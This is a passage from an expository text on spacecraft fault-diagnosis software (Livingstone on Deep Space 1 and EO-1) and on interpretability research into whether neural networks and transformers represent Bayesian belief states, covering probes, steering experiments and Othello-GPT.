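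In March 1999 the project's managers limited the ion engine to 12 hours of thrust. They also did not want Remote Agent to switch the camera off after each use, because that affected the camera's temperature. The team replaced the six-day scenario with a two-day version in which the simulated switch fault stayed active throughout, so that Remote Agent could never turn the camera off. This change also removed the planned opportunity to tell Livingstone that the switch was fixed.

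A deadlock in the executive ended the two-day run early, and the team estimated that the run had met about 70% of its objectives. The team wrote a six-hour scenario for the remaining 30%, with ion thrusting, three simulated failures and two back-to-back plans. According to Rayman, Remote Agent reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped working, correctly traced a fault to a sensor rather than the device it measured, and changed its method of attitude control when a thruster stuck closed. Neither Rayman's account nor the longer ones by Bernard and colleagues and Nayak and colleagues mention anyone on the ground changing Livingstone's estimate during either run.

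All three accounts and JPL's announcement nevertheless state that the experiment met 100% of its objectives, and NASA wrote on the experiment's home page that the second run accomplished everything that remained. But the published accounts do not show how the team met this objective in flight. Perhaps ground staff sent an update that nobody thought worth describing. NASA posted a transcript of the telemetry from the second run, which would be a good place to look for one.

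The evidence that the feature worked is stronger for ground tests. The team used the six-day scenario and a shorter one for all its integration and testing until March 1999, and its faster simulators could run all six days in under an hour, so it very likely rehearsed the update to the camera switch many times.

### A wrong estimate of the ion engine

The run on 21 May went well until it was time to start the ion engine. Remote Agent sent the engine a preparatory command and, according to Rayman, the engine behaved correctly. Livingstone should then have received a monitor value confirming the change. Bernard and colleagues report that the value was lost between the spacecraft's flight software and the program that relayed messages to Remote Agent, and that the cause remained unknown. From then on, Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state differed from its actual state. The accounts do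 not specify which mode Livingstone had inferred.

The monitors did not repeat their values at regular intervals, so no later message corrected the estimate. Bernard and colleagues write that repeating the values could have prevented the problem. The team knew that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages and had decided that fixing this was beyond the scope of the experiment.

When no confirmation arrived, Remote Agent stopped the engine's startup sequence and continued with the rest of its plan. Nayak and colleagues consider this the correct response, and both they and Bernard and colleagues call the discrepancy benign. Thrusting was the only planned activity that Remote Agent failed to carry out that day, and the team could accept this because Remote Agent had already run the engine earlier in the week. The same error could have seriously harmed a mission that needed the thrust to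 reach its target on time.

Stanley took its colours from Livingstone's estimate, so it would have displayed the wrong mode as clearly as the right one. The ground copy of Livingstone would have reproduced the error, because it used the same model and started from variables reported by the spacecraft. PacketView could detect packets lost on the way to Earth, but this message was lost on board.

Ground staff traced the problem using a different part of the telemetry, a record of messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the flight software. Bernard and colleagues write that this record immediately narrowed the cause to a monitor message that either the flight software had not sent or Remote Agent had not received. Staff would have needed data that did not depend on Livingstone's estimate to find out what the engine was doing.

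In principle, operators could have corrected this error with a health update that gave the engine's true status. None of the accounts reports that anyone tried. Using the engine again would have required a new plan, which the planner took 50 to 90 minutes to write on the spacecraft's computer. There was little reason to attempt this, because the whole run had only six hours and the thrusting objective had already been met.

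Livingstone handled the simulated sensor failure in the same run because its model included sensors as components that could fail. The model did not include the flight software that delivered the readings, so no candidate could include a lost message. The unknown-failure mode did not help because it applied only to components in the model.

Tests of Livingstone before the flight concentrated on its model. The team ran 110 test cases covering the most likely failures and repeated them after each major software release. Between April 1997 and April 1999, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports on the whole experiment. Only 85 concerned Livingstone, compared with 233 for the planner and 100 for the executive. Very few reports about Livingstone's reasoning engine or models came in the last four months. Bernard and colleagues attribute this stability to mature technology and a task that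 changed little during the project. They add that many parts of the model interacted only loosely, so the team could test them separately.

These results are good evidence for the model, but little evidence about whether the right readings would reach it. The 110 cases ran on testbeds where simulators written by the Remote Agent team replaced the flight software. The team ran only 22 different tests of Remote Agent as a whole on the testbeds that used the actual flight software. Bernard and colleagues acknowledge that, because resources were limited, they focused their formal tests on the models and tested the interfaces between programs only as a side effect.

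## Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One, 2004 to 2005

The original Livingstone carried forward only the most likely states, so it could drop the true one early and could not recover it. Livingstone 2 stored histories, which Kurien and Nayak call trajectories. A trajectory records which components worked normally and which failed at each step. When new readings ruled out every trajectory it was tracking, the program could go back and place a failure at an earlier step.

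### Revising a diagnosis

Livingstone 2 measured likelihood in ranks, whole numbers that stand for orders of magnitude. Normal behaviour has rank 0, and less likely behaviour has a higher rank. The rank of a trajectory is the sum of the ranks of its failures. In Kurien and Nayak's published procedure, the program tracks the trajectories at the lowest rank that fits the readings. After each command, it extends them assuming that nothing new has failed. If at least one fits the new readings, it continues. If none does, it raises the rank by one and generates new trajectories, leaving out any that contain a known conflict.

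If each rank in the heater example stands for a factor of ten in probability, a stuck switch, at 0.008, rounds to rank 2, and a failed current sensor, at 0.003, rounds to rank 3. Suppose that the thermometer can also fail, at rank 3, and that engineers have written a rule that the spot never warms up while the heater is unpowered.

Ground staff command the heater on, and the current sensor reads zero. No explanation of rank 0 or 1 fits this reading. At rank 2 the program finds that a stuck switch would explain it and stops searching, so its list doesn't include a failed current sensor. The thermometer then shows a rise. A program that stored only the present state, with the switch stuck, could explain the rise only by adding a second failure, a broken thermometer. Livingstone 2 can also revise its diagnosis of earlier events. A stuck switch plus a broken thermometer has rank 5, but a current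 sensor that had already failed when the heater came on has rank 3 and explains both readings. The program reaches the rank 3 explanation first and drops the stuck switch.

Livingstone 2 uses the same method for the pump and valves that the original Livingstone couldn't diagnose correctly. A single early driver failure has a lower rank than two later valve failures, so the program diagnoses the driver failure. If staff command only one valve at first, the program may diagnose a failure in that valve, then drop that diagnosis when the second valve doesn't open either.

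Like the original Livingstone, Livingstone 2 could not treat a reading as merely unlikely, so it revises its diagnosis in the heater example only because of the strict rule about warming. Without that rule, it would keep reporting a stuck switch.

Storing a full copy of the model for every step would have taken a lot of memory, since the Deep Space 1 model alone had 13,503 clauses. Livingstone 2 added variables only for the components that a command involved, and it discarded old readings. As a result, it could accept a false history that a discarded reading would have ruled out, although later readings may still rule it out. Kurien and Nayak tested the program on a 59-component model of a plant for making rocket fuel on Mars, where each step added an average of 36 clauses. It found eight explanations for a flow fault in 0.19 seconds. In another run, the same fault kept returning after staff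 repaired it. The fourth occurrence took almost three and a half minutes to diagnose because the program had to consider many combinations of related past failures.

### Ranked candidates on the satellite

NASA launched the satellite Earth Observing One (EO-1) in November 2000 to photograph the Earth and test new technology. In September 2004 engineers uploaded Livingstone 2 to it. The program ran alongside the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, JPL software that planned and commanded the satellite's imaging. Hayden, Sweet and Christa's *Livingstone Model-Based Diagnosis of Earth Observing One* describes a model of 12 components, compared with 57 on Deep Space 1. Seven belonged to the Advanced Land Imager camera, three to the Hyperion camera, and two to the data recorder.

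Livingstone 2 reported each ambiguity group as a list of candidates with their ranks. The engineers first tested the software on a ground copy of the satellite's computers, where they altered telemetry to imitate faults.

| Simulated fault | Candidates that Livingstone 2 reported |
|---|---|
| Land Imager cover stuck closed | Cover stuck closed; or cover stuck partway and one position sensor failed |
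| Hyperion cover stuck open | Cover stuck open; or its position sensor failed |
| Hyperion cover position sensor failed | Cover stuck open; or its position sensor failed |
| Recorder fails to record | Unknown fault in the recorder's software |
| Land Imager data gate stuck disabled | None |

Livingstone 2 produced the same two candidates for both Hyperion faults because nothing in the telemetry distinguished the faults. The pair is useful to an operator because it shows that the sensor is as suspect as the cover. Livingstone 2 detected 14 faults in these tests and ended with two candidates for ten of them.

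The list could be incomplete, however. For the Land Imager's stuck cover, a third candidate, the failure of both position sensors, also fitted the readings and was as likely as the double fault in the table. It was left out because the engineers had to cut the search short to suit the satellite's slow processor. An in-flight checkout test, described by Hayden, Sweet and colleagues in *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*, seems to show the same effect. The test simulated two unrelated faults, one in each camera. Each fault could lie in a component or in its sensor, which makes four combinations, but the operators' screen listed three. The missing one, a stuck Hyperion cover with a failed power sensor on the Land Imager, would presumably have fitted just as well.

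In another flight test, Livingstone 2 revised its diagnosis much as it did in the heater example. The Land Imager had one sensor to detect whether its cover was fully open and another to detect whether it was fully closed. The engineers made the first sensor report "not fully open" throughout the test. After a command to open the cover, Livingstone 2 listed two candidates, that the sensor had failed or that the cover had stuck partway. After a later command to close the cover, the second sensor reported that it was fully closed. A stuck cover could not have closed, so Livingstone 2 kept only the sensor failure as a candidate.

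Both candidates had been on the list from the start, so a program without stored history could also have eliminated the wrong one. The published flight results describe no case in which Livingstone 2 had to recover an explanation it had discarded. The evidence for that ability comes from Kurien and Nayak's ground tests.

### Results of the flight

Hayden, Sweet and Shulman report in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* that 16 of 17 planned scenarios succeeded in flight. Two of the 17 were normal imaging runs, so Livingstone 2 correctly diagnosed 14 of 15 simulated faults. The engineers counted a diagnosis as correct if it included the simulated fault, at any rank, and every other candidate was also possible.

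The exception was the Land Imager's data gate, whose status indicates whether the camera is acquiring an image. Ground tests had already shown the problem. The gate received commands to enable and then disable before any telemetry confirmed the first change. By the time a reading of "disabled" arrived, a working gate would have given the same reading. Livingstone 2 treated every component as working unless a reading contradicted this, so it missed the fault.

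The team then left the program running for longer periods.

| Start of run | Length | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2004 | 22 days | Yes |
| 12 January 2005 | 49 hours | None |
| 16 April 2005 | 23 days | None |
| 20 May 2005 | 41 days | None |
| 11 July 2005 | 55 days | Yes, at the end |

The total is at least about 143 days, according to Hayden and colleagues. The satellite carried out about 15 imaging sessions a day, or more than 2,000 in all, so two false alarms is a small number. But no real fault occurred in the modelled components, so the flight did not test how well Livingstone 2 could diagnose real faults. The model left out attitude control and power because they vary continuously and are hard to describe with a few named modes. A few EO-1 components had failed before the experiment, but the engineers did not have time to model them.

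Hayden and colleagues contradict themselves about the longest run. In their conclusion they mention 55 days without false positives, but in their table and main text they report a false alarm at the end of the run. The table and text are right, because they include the log entries behind the alarm. The time stamps, read in the usual way as seconds since the start of 1970, fall on 4 September 2005, 55 days after the run began. Perhaps they wrote the conclusion before the last day.

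Both false alarms came from problems with command messages. In December 2004, an imaging session overlapped with a transmission of image data to the ground. Livingstone 2 received the changes in the recorder's telemetry but not the commands that had caused them, so normal behaviour looked like a fault. The team knew about this problem and fixed it in the next version of the software.

In September 2005, the processor was running at full capacity, which delayed the software that passed messages to Livingstone 2. The message that the Land Imager's motor had power arrived about 0.3 seconds before the message about the command to turn it on. Hayden and colleagues write that Livingstone 2 behaved correctly given the information it received. That is fair, but an operator would still have seen a fault that did not exist. The model did not include possible failures in message delivery, as with the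 ion engine on Deep Space 1.

### What staff could see and change

A few weeks after the upload, NASA's *Software enables satellite self-service in space* (2004) announced that Livingstone 2 would give flight controllers several suggestions of what might have gone wrong. It did, but in some respects operators had less access than on Deep Space 1. They had a telemetry page of text and numbers, whereas Deep Space 1's staff had Stanley's coloured diagram. The page listed the candidates, their ranks and the mode of the last component to change, so if several components changed in quick succession, operators saw only the last. To save bandwidth, the team did not transmit a history of mode changes for this display, but staff could download and decode the log files after a test.

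Livingstone 2 could also explain a diagnosis by listing the chain of inferences behind it, but this function was part of the debugging code, which the team left out of the flight version. Using it would have required more bandwidth, a new type of telemetry packet and a way for operators to send queries to the satellite. Staff on the ground could still work through the model's rules by hand, but they could not query the running program for the inferences behind a diagnosis, such as a fault in a particular sensor.

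Livingstone 2 could not determine the satellite's starting state from sensor data, so the engineers had it assume the idle configuration. The startup procedure checked that the satellite was idle, because starting the program during an imaging session would have caused false alarms.

A reported fault stayed on the list until someone shut the program down, even if the component had recovered or a backup had taken over. Otherwise, the list cleared only if so many things failed at once that the search could not find an explanation within its limits. An empty list could therefore mean that everything was working or that the failures were too extensive to diagnose.

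Operators could start and stop the program, change how long it waited for telemetry after a command, and download or delete its logs. The ground commands that Hayden and colleagues list include nothing like Deep Space 1's health update, which let staff declare a single component healthy or failed. Restarting the program cleared a wrong diagnosis along with everything else.

However, operators could replace the model without spending several days uploading the program again. The engineers had made this separation between program and model a condition of success. If staff found that a rule led to the wrong interpretation of a certain reading, they could correct the rule, and the correction, unlike a health update, would outlast a restart.

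Livingstone 2 did not influence what EO-1 did. The planner did not use its diagnoses, and the team did not fly the part of the software that recommends recoveries. A wrong diagnosis could therefore mislead people but not cause a wrong command.

### Comparison with the existing alarms

EO-1 already had automatic alarms that compared individual readings with fixed limits. One monitored the battery's state of charge. If the charge fell below 85% for three readings in a row, the alarm sent a message, and at a second limit of 70% it shut down some equipment and put the satellite into a safe state. A backup in the power system monitored the battery's voltage. If the voltage fell below 25.2 volts, the backup set the recorded charge to 50%, whatever the real value was, so that the charge alarm would go off. This was a quick way to trigger the right action, but it made the recorded charge an unreliable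 estimate of the real one.

Hayden and colleagues list several weaknesses of these alarms. A single loss of power could set off many alarms without identifying the common cause. The alarms also could not recognise a failed sensor, show alternative explanations or record when a failure happened. Livingstone 2 could do all of this. In one test, the Land Imager's cover did not move because its power supply had failed, and Livingstone 2 identified the power supply as the fault and ruled out the cover.

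The alarms were easier to correct. Each was a short rule, usually about a single reading, and operators could switch it off without affecting the others. One went off when a camera's cover was open and the satellite began to turn towards the Sun. Turning that way is safe in the Earth's shadow, so operators switched the alarm off for those manoeuvres and turned it back on afterwards. The alarms also acted on what they detected, whereas Livingstone 2 only reported what it found.

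No spacecraft project adopted Livingstone after the two flights. Kurien and Moreno, who had worked on both, wrote in *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft* (2010) that they knew of no project that had adopted any other model-based diagnosis in operations. They concluded that their expectations had rested on mistaken assumptions about costs and benefits. They proposed estimating how much such software could have been worth by calculating what a perfect diagnosis and recovery system would have saved on a completed mission.

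### Later tests and estimators

Engineers deciding whether to use such a program need to know how often it is wrong, and hand-written tests may not be enough to tell them. In *Simulation-Based Verification of Livingstone Applications*, Lindsey and Pecheur describe Livingstone PathFinder, a tool that ran the diagnosis program against a simulator. It ran every sequence of commands and faults that a scenario allowed and compared each diagnosis with the simulator's true state. They applied it to a 535-component model of the propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle that NASA cancelled before it flew.

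Lindsey and Pecheur considered errors most informative when every candidate includes a fault that has not happened. A scenario based on the engineers' own 30 test cases produced no such errors, while a larger one, which combined commands and faults automatically and covered more than 10,000 states, produced five. In one, a valve received a command to close but stuck open. Livingstone's first four candidates were all faults in a position sensor, each at a different time, and the fifth was an unknown fault in the valve. The model had a "stuck open" mode for this valve, but no candidate included it. Lindsey and Pecheur had not found the cause when they wrote, but they suspected badly chosen ranks, a search that stopped too soon, or an error in the program.

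The simulator was a second copy of Livingstone with the same model. This let them test the reasoning separately from the model but could not reveal differences between the model and the real hardware, which they call a main source of problems.

Later estimators came closer to the exact belief state. Livingstone ranked each history separately, but Best-First Belief State Enumeration, a method from 2005, adds up the probabilities of the tracked histories that lead to the same state. *Scalable Model-Based Discrete Mode Estimation for a Lunar Rover Power System*, a 2026 conference paper by Gomez, Hasnain and colleagues, presents a new version of Mini-ME, an estimator that can also treat a reading as weak evidence. Before operation, software lists every possible combination of modes and calculates the transition and observation probabilities. During operation, Mini-ME applies the exact update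 from the heater example to the whole list.

Gomez and colleagues tested Mini-ME on a simulated power system for Endurance, a proposed lunar rover. The model had two hidden variables, one for charging and one for electrical load, each with four values. When they replaced 10% of the readings with wrong ones, the estimate sometimes changed briefly but soon returned to the right mode. When they made Mini-ME treat every reading as certain, as Livingstone did, the wrong readings repeatedly produced wrong diagnoses.

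Mini-ME was also faster than two Livingstone-style searches that Gomez and colleagues wrote for comparison. On a test with one simulated fault, it took 0.0085 seconds, or 0.054 seconds when it treated readings as uncertain, while the searches took 1.9 and 6.7 seconds.

These results come from a very small problem. Two variables with four values each allow at most 16 combinations, and Gomez and colleagues set the probabilities by hand, using data from the same simulator they used for the tests. They expect the advantage over search to grow with the size of the system, because the heavy computation happens in advance. But the list grows exponentially with the number of components. Twelve components, as on EO-1, with four modes each would allow almost 17 million combinations before the software removed the impossible ones.

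## Small networks whose correct belief can be calculated

Mini-ME can apply the exact update because its list of states is short. Short lists also help researchers who study neural networks. If they know every hidden state and probability, they can calculate the belief an ideal observer would hold after each observation and compare it with the network's activations.

### Agents trained only to estimate reward

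In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate action values. An action's value is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The trained agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, so its behaviour depends on what the network has stored, whereas the agent that Guo and colleagues studied wandered at random. The training signal contains only rewards, not the hidden state or the correct belief.

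In the simplest task, an agent starts at one end of a corridor in a T-shaped maze and sees whether the treasure lies up or down. It then has to walk to the junction and turn the right way. In a noisier version, it moves in a random direction 30% of the time. In another task, a hiker heads for a mountain top with only noisy readings of its altitude, and in a harder version it also doesn't know which way it is facing. The mazes have few enough states that the correct belief can be calculated exactly with Bayes' rule. Positions on the mountain are continuous, so the researchers approximated the belief with a set of sample positions.

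They compared belief and network by mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. One bit is enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. They estimated it with a method called MINE, which trains a separate network T to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. A matching pair consists of the agent's activations h and the correct belief b at the same moment. For any T,

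I(h; b) ≥ E_matched[T(h, b)] − log E_mismatched[exp T(h, b)]

where I is the mutual information and E is an average over pairs. Training T to raise the right-hand side brings this lower bound closer to the true value.

The maze can be used to check the estimator. With a corridor of length 50, the maze has 102 non-terminal states, and an optimal agent visits them equally often, so the belief contains log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best agents reached an estimated 6.5 bits. With a corridor of length 100, the limit is 7.66 bits, and the best agents reached about 7.0.

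Mutual information rose during training in every task, and agents with more of it tended to earn more reward.

| Task | Linear correlation with reward | Rank correlation with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Noisy maze, length 50 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain, unknown heading | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the two deterministic mazes, no agent earned the maximum reward with less than 5 bits of mutual information between its memory and the correct belief. But training could have raised both the mutual information and the reward without one causing the other, and Lambrechts and colleagues did not test this by altering an agent's memory. High mutual information also doesn't mean that a simple probe could recover the belief, because the measure counts information however complex its encoding.

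### Translating between a network and the exact calculation

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) examined the form of the stored information more closely in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. In meta-learning, a network trains on many related tasks, so that it has to work out each new one from experience. The researchers trained networks on ten kinds of prediction task, such as guessing the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and four kinds of bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The optimal strategy for each task can be calculated, and the trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones.

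The researchers then trained small neural networks to translate internal states in both directions between the original networks and the exact Bayesian agent. Translation from a network to the agent worked well, and the output computed from the translated state closely matched the network's original output. Translation in the other direction sometimes failed, and the researchers suspect this is because the networks store more than they need. For example, the Bayesian agent only counts heads and tails, so it is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. The network may be in a different state after each, so no single network state corresponds to two heads and one tail. An operator who wanted to write a corrected belief into such a network would need this harder translation.

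In the bandit tasks, the translated states matched about as well before training as after it. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a reservoir effect, in which a large random network gives nearly every history its own pattern of activations and a flexible translator can compute the belief from that pattern. Hewitt and Liang found the same weakness in flexible probes.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

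Most language models are transformers, which can use all earlier tokens (the units of text they process) at every step, so they don't have to compress the past into one running memory. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers form beliefs anyway. The residual stream is the list of activations at each token position that every layer reads and adds to.

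The main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and produces the tokens A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05, then emits a token. State 1 emits A 85% of the time and B and C 7.5% of the time each. States 2 and 3 favour B and C respectively, in the same proportions. Applying the Bayes update to a few short sequences gives the following beliefs.

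| Tokens so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Position in the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | Centre |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | Near corner 1 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 | Very near corner 1 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | Near the side joining corners 1 and 2 |

Three probabilities that add up to one define a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the point's distance from the opposite side gives the probability of that state. The beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal, a figure that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, because each new token applies the same kind of distortion to the figure.

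Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token and recorded its 64 final-layer activations for every input sequence. They fitted the linear map b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the activations, b is the correct belief, and W and c are constants chosen to minimise the squared error. The map's outputs closely reproduced the fractal formed by the correct beliefs.

A regression on 64 numbers might produce the expected shape by accident, so the researchers ran several controls. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. The error also fell during training, so the pattern did not come from the network's design alone.

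In Mess3, a belief and the prediction it implies are closely tied, so the map might have recovered only the prediction. Shai and colleagues therefore tried a second process, RRXOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle began can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. The transformer still represented these states differently. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the recovered ones, while differences in next-token probabilities explained 31%. No single layer contained the full pattern, which the researchers found only after joining the activations of all layers.

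The recovered belief is close to the exact one but probably never becomes identical. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 similar networks on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues, and one for a hundred times as long. The error in the recovered beliefs fell steadily at first, but in the longest run it later rose and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was settling on a nearby approximation, since a transformer of limited size cannot express the exact belief. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes such an approximation. The exact rule updates the belief one token at a time, whereas a transformer's attention combines evidence from earlier tokens in parallel.

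### Why training favours a belief, and what it can leave out

Both kinds of training make it useful for a network to store a belief, although neither explicitly requires it. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that two histories that lead to the same belief have the same action values. An agent that stores the belief can therefore discard everything else about the past.

Prediction creates a similar pressure. Suppose a recurrent network has identified its position in the RRXOR cycle and has just received the first random bit. That bit doesn't help predict the second, which is random and independent of it. But the third bit is the XOR of the first two, so a network that had discarded the first bit could predict the third no better than chance.

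This argument is weaker for transformers, which can look back at the first bit when they need it. Shai and colleagues concede that the implication for transformers is much less obvious. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear pattern in trained transformers is therefore an experimental finding, not something the theory guarantees.

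The theory does show which facts a network can afford to lose. By the definition in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a summary b of the past is a belief state if

E[f(future) | b] = E[f(future) | history]

for every function f of the future tokens. In other words, b has to support every prediction as well as the full history does. It doesn't have to contain anything that never affects a future token.

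An agent trained on reward can lose even more information, because it needs only what affects future reward. How much it needs depends on its training objective. To act well in the maze, the agent mainly has to remember which way to turn, which is one bit. To estimate values, it also needs its position, because Lambrechts and colleagues discounted rewards by 2% per step. A treasure worth 4 counts for about 3.3 from ten steps away and 1.8 from forty. The need to track position may be why the best agents stored at least 5 bits.

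Lambrechts and colleagues tested the argument by adding variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. The agent received noisy readings of them along with its normal observations. During training, its memory gradually held more information about the variables that mattered and less about those that didn't. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached its best performance in the maze. However, with four extra variables, the maze agent still stored more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

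Livingstone's engineers also left out facts that didn't affect decisions, such as why a switch had stuck, but anyone who reads the model can see that it doesn't distinguish the causes. If a network merged those causes, a probe for the cause would fail, and an operator could not easily tell whether the network lacked the information or the probe had missed it.

Networks may also merge states that should be kept separate. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested how trained models generalise when they learn a new task from a few examples. Models trained on moves along a line tended to treat positions alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when their distances from the end differed. One remedy is to train networks to predict future observations as well. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) describes agents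 trained both to do this and to earn reward, which brings their internal states closer to the exact belief.

### Accurate probes that read unused directions

Shai and colleagues showed that a probe could recover the triangle, but did not test whether the network used the information the probe recovered. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on the same trained network. They changed its activations so that the probe would read a chosen belief, then checked whether the next-token prediction changed to match. When they used the same ordinary regression as Shai and colleagues, the prediction barely changed.

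The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. For one direction in the space of activations, the weight is

w = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the belief and the activations along that direction, v is the variance of the activations along it, and n is the number of examples. The term λ is a penalty on large weights, and ordinary regression sets it to zero. If the activations hardly vary along some direction, v is tiny, and even a trace of covariance produces an enormous weight. The probe then relies on faint signals that the network may ignore. Ridge regression uses a positive λ, which keeps such weights small.

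Emneby and colleagues also used a method called DAS, which searches directly for the directions that change the output correctly.

| Method | Error in the recovered belief | Error in the prediction after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression was about 40 times more accurate than ridge regression at recovering the belief, but about 100 times worse at changing the prediction. The network therefore uses a belief, but the version it uses gives a more distorted triangle. Testing the probes on new sequences would not have exposed the problem, because ordinary regression was still more accurate there. An operator who chose the most accurate probe would have been able to read the belief very well but not to correct it. The strength of the ridge penalty also matters, and Emneby and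 colleagues chose it by measuring the effect of their changes.

A probe may also recover a belief that training did not create. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and compared them with untrained copies. On the medium-difficulty version, the probe's average error was 0.0246 for trained networks and 0.0247 for untrained ones. A probe given only the last four tokens had a lower error, 0.0114. The processes change state often, so the belief probably depends mostly on recent tokens, and even an untrained transformer keeps information about those tokens. In Shai and colleagues' networks, the error fell with training, so this explanation can't account for their whole result.

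### From known processes to ordinary language models

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which hidden states the probe should look for and could calculate the correct probabilities from the dynamics. Nobody knows the hidden states or the dynamics for ordinary text. If a probe fails on a large language model, the model may lack the belief, or the researchers may have looked for the wrong states.

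Size is another obstacle, because an unrestricted belief over a million states varies in 999,999 dimensions. That is far more than a residual stream has, so a large model would have to compress the belief. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found one way that networks do this. They ran five small processes in parallel and combined their outputs into single tokens. A joint belief about all five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in only 10. After a network was trained on these tokens, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations, so it had apparently learned to represent the five processes separately.

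Keeping a separate belief about each part loses no information if the parts are independent given the tokens. When the researchers linked the parts, the networks still learned separate beliefs first, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate, and only gradually added dimensions. In the heater example, this shortcut would discard the most useful information, the link between components on which an ambiguity group depends. After the zero reading, the switch is stuck with probability 73% and the sensor has failed with probability 27%. If a network stored only these two numbers and treated the components as independent, it would give a 20% chance that both had failed and a 20% chance that both were working. But the reading rules out both working, and a double failure is very unlikely.

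*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language, in a setup where the correct belief could still be calculated. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while software pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the current one was replaced by a neighbour. A 110-million-parameter transformer then learned from the text alone. Jerpelea knew the rules for the changes and the writer's token probabilities, so could calculate the exact belief about the current direction. A linear probe on the transformer explained 49% of the variation in that belief. The probe's leading guess was right 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the exact belief. A second transformer learned from text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, and a probe on it still explained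 41%. Most of the first probe's score therefore came from recognising the current direction rather than from knowing which direction was likely to come next.

Existing language models can also track a hidden process that first appears in their prompt. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models long sequences from processes with known hidden states, and in most cases the models' predictions approached the optimum. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a probe could recover the exact belief, and changing the activations in later layers changed the predictions as expected. When the process required evidence from many past tokens, the belief was also readable in the earliest layers, but changing the activations there did not have this effect. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered the belief, but even replacing all the activations at a given layer and position failed to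 steer the predictions.

Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the belief from a limited window of recent observations rather than carrying out the full update. On a spacecraft, such an estimator could lose an early reading essential to the diagnosis.

A belief in a large model may also have a shape that a linear probe describes poorly. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions approximated the bell curve, and its activations encoded the mean and spread on a curved surface.

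In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for triangles and similar figures in Gemma-2-9B. This model was trained on ordinary text, and there was no exact belief to compare the figures with. The search found 13 candidate groups of features. Levinson tested whether position within a group's figure predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version of the test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. The comparison with random groups is weak evidence, because all three would fail about a quarter of the time even if random groups passed as often as the real ones.

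Levinson also tried to steer the model's text towards particular corners, but only in candidate groups where a second language model acting as judge could to some degree recognise text from at least two corners. Only one of the five groups that had passed the prediction test met this condition. Its steering score was 0.419, not far above the best random group's 0.358. Its three corners seemed to stand for text in the third, first and second person, but the judge could not reliably recognise text from the second-person corner. Levinson had a language model name the corners from examples of text near them and had no list of true states to check the names against, whereas Livingstone's engineers named its modes before it made a diagnosis.

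## Othello-GPT: reading and changing a network's board

In a board game, a short program can compute every position from the moves, which gives the list of true states that Levinson lacked. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves.

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the trapped discs then change colour. The same disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but it takes some work to determine who holds them.

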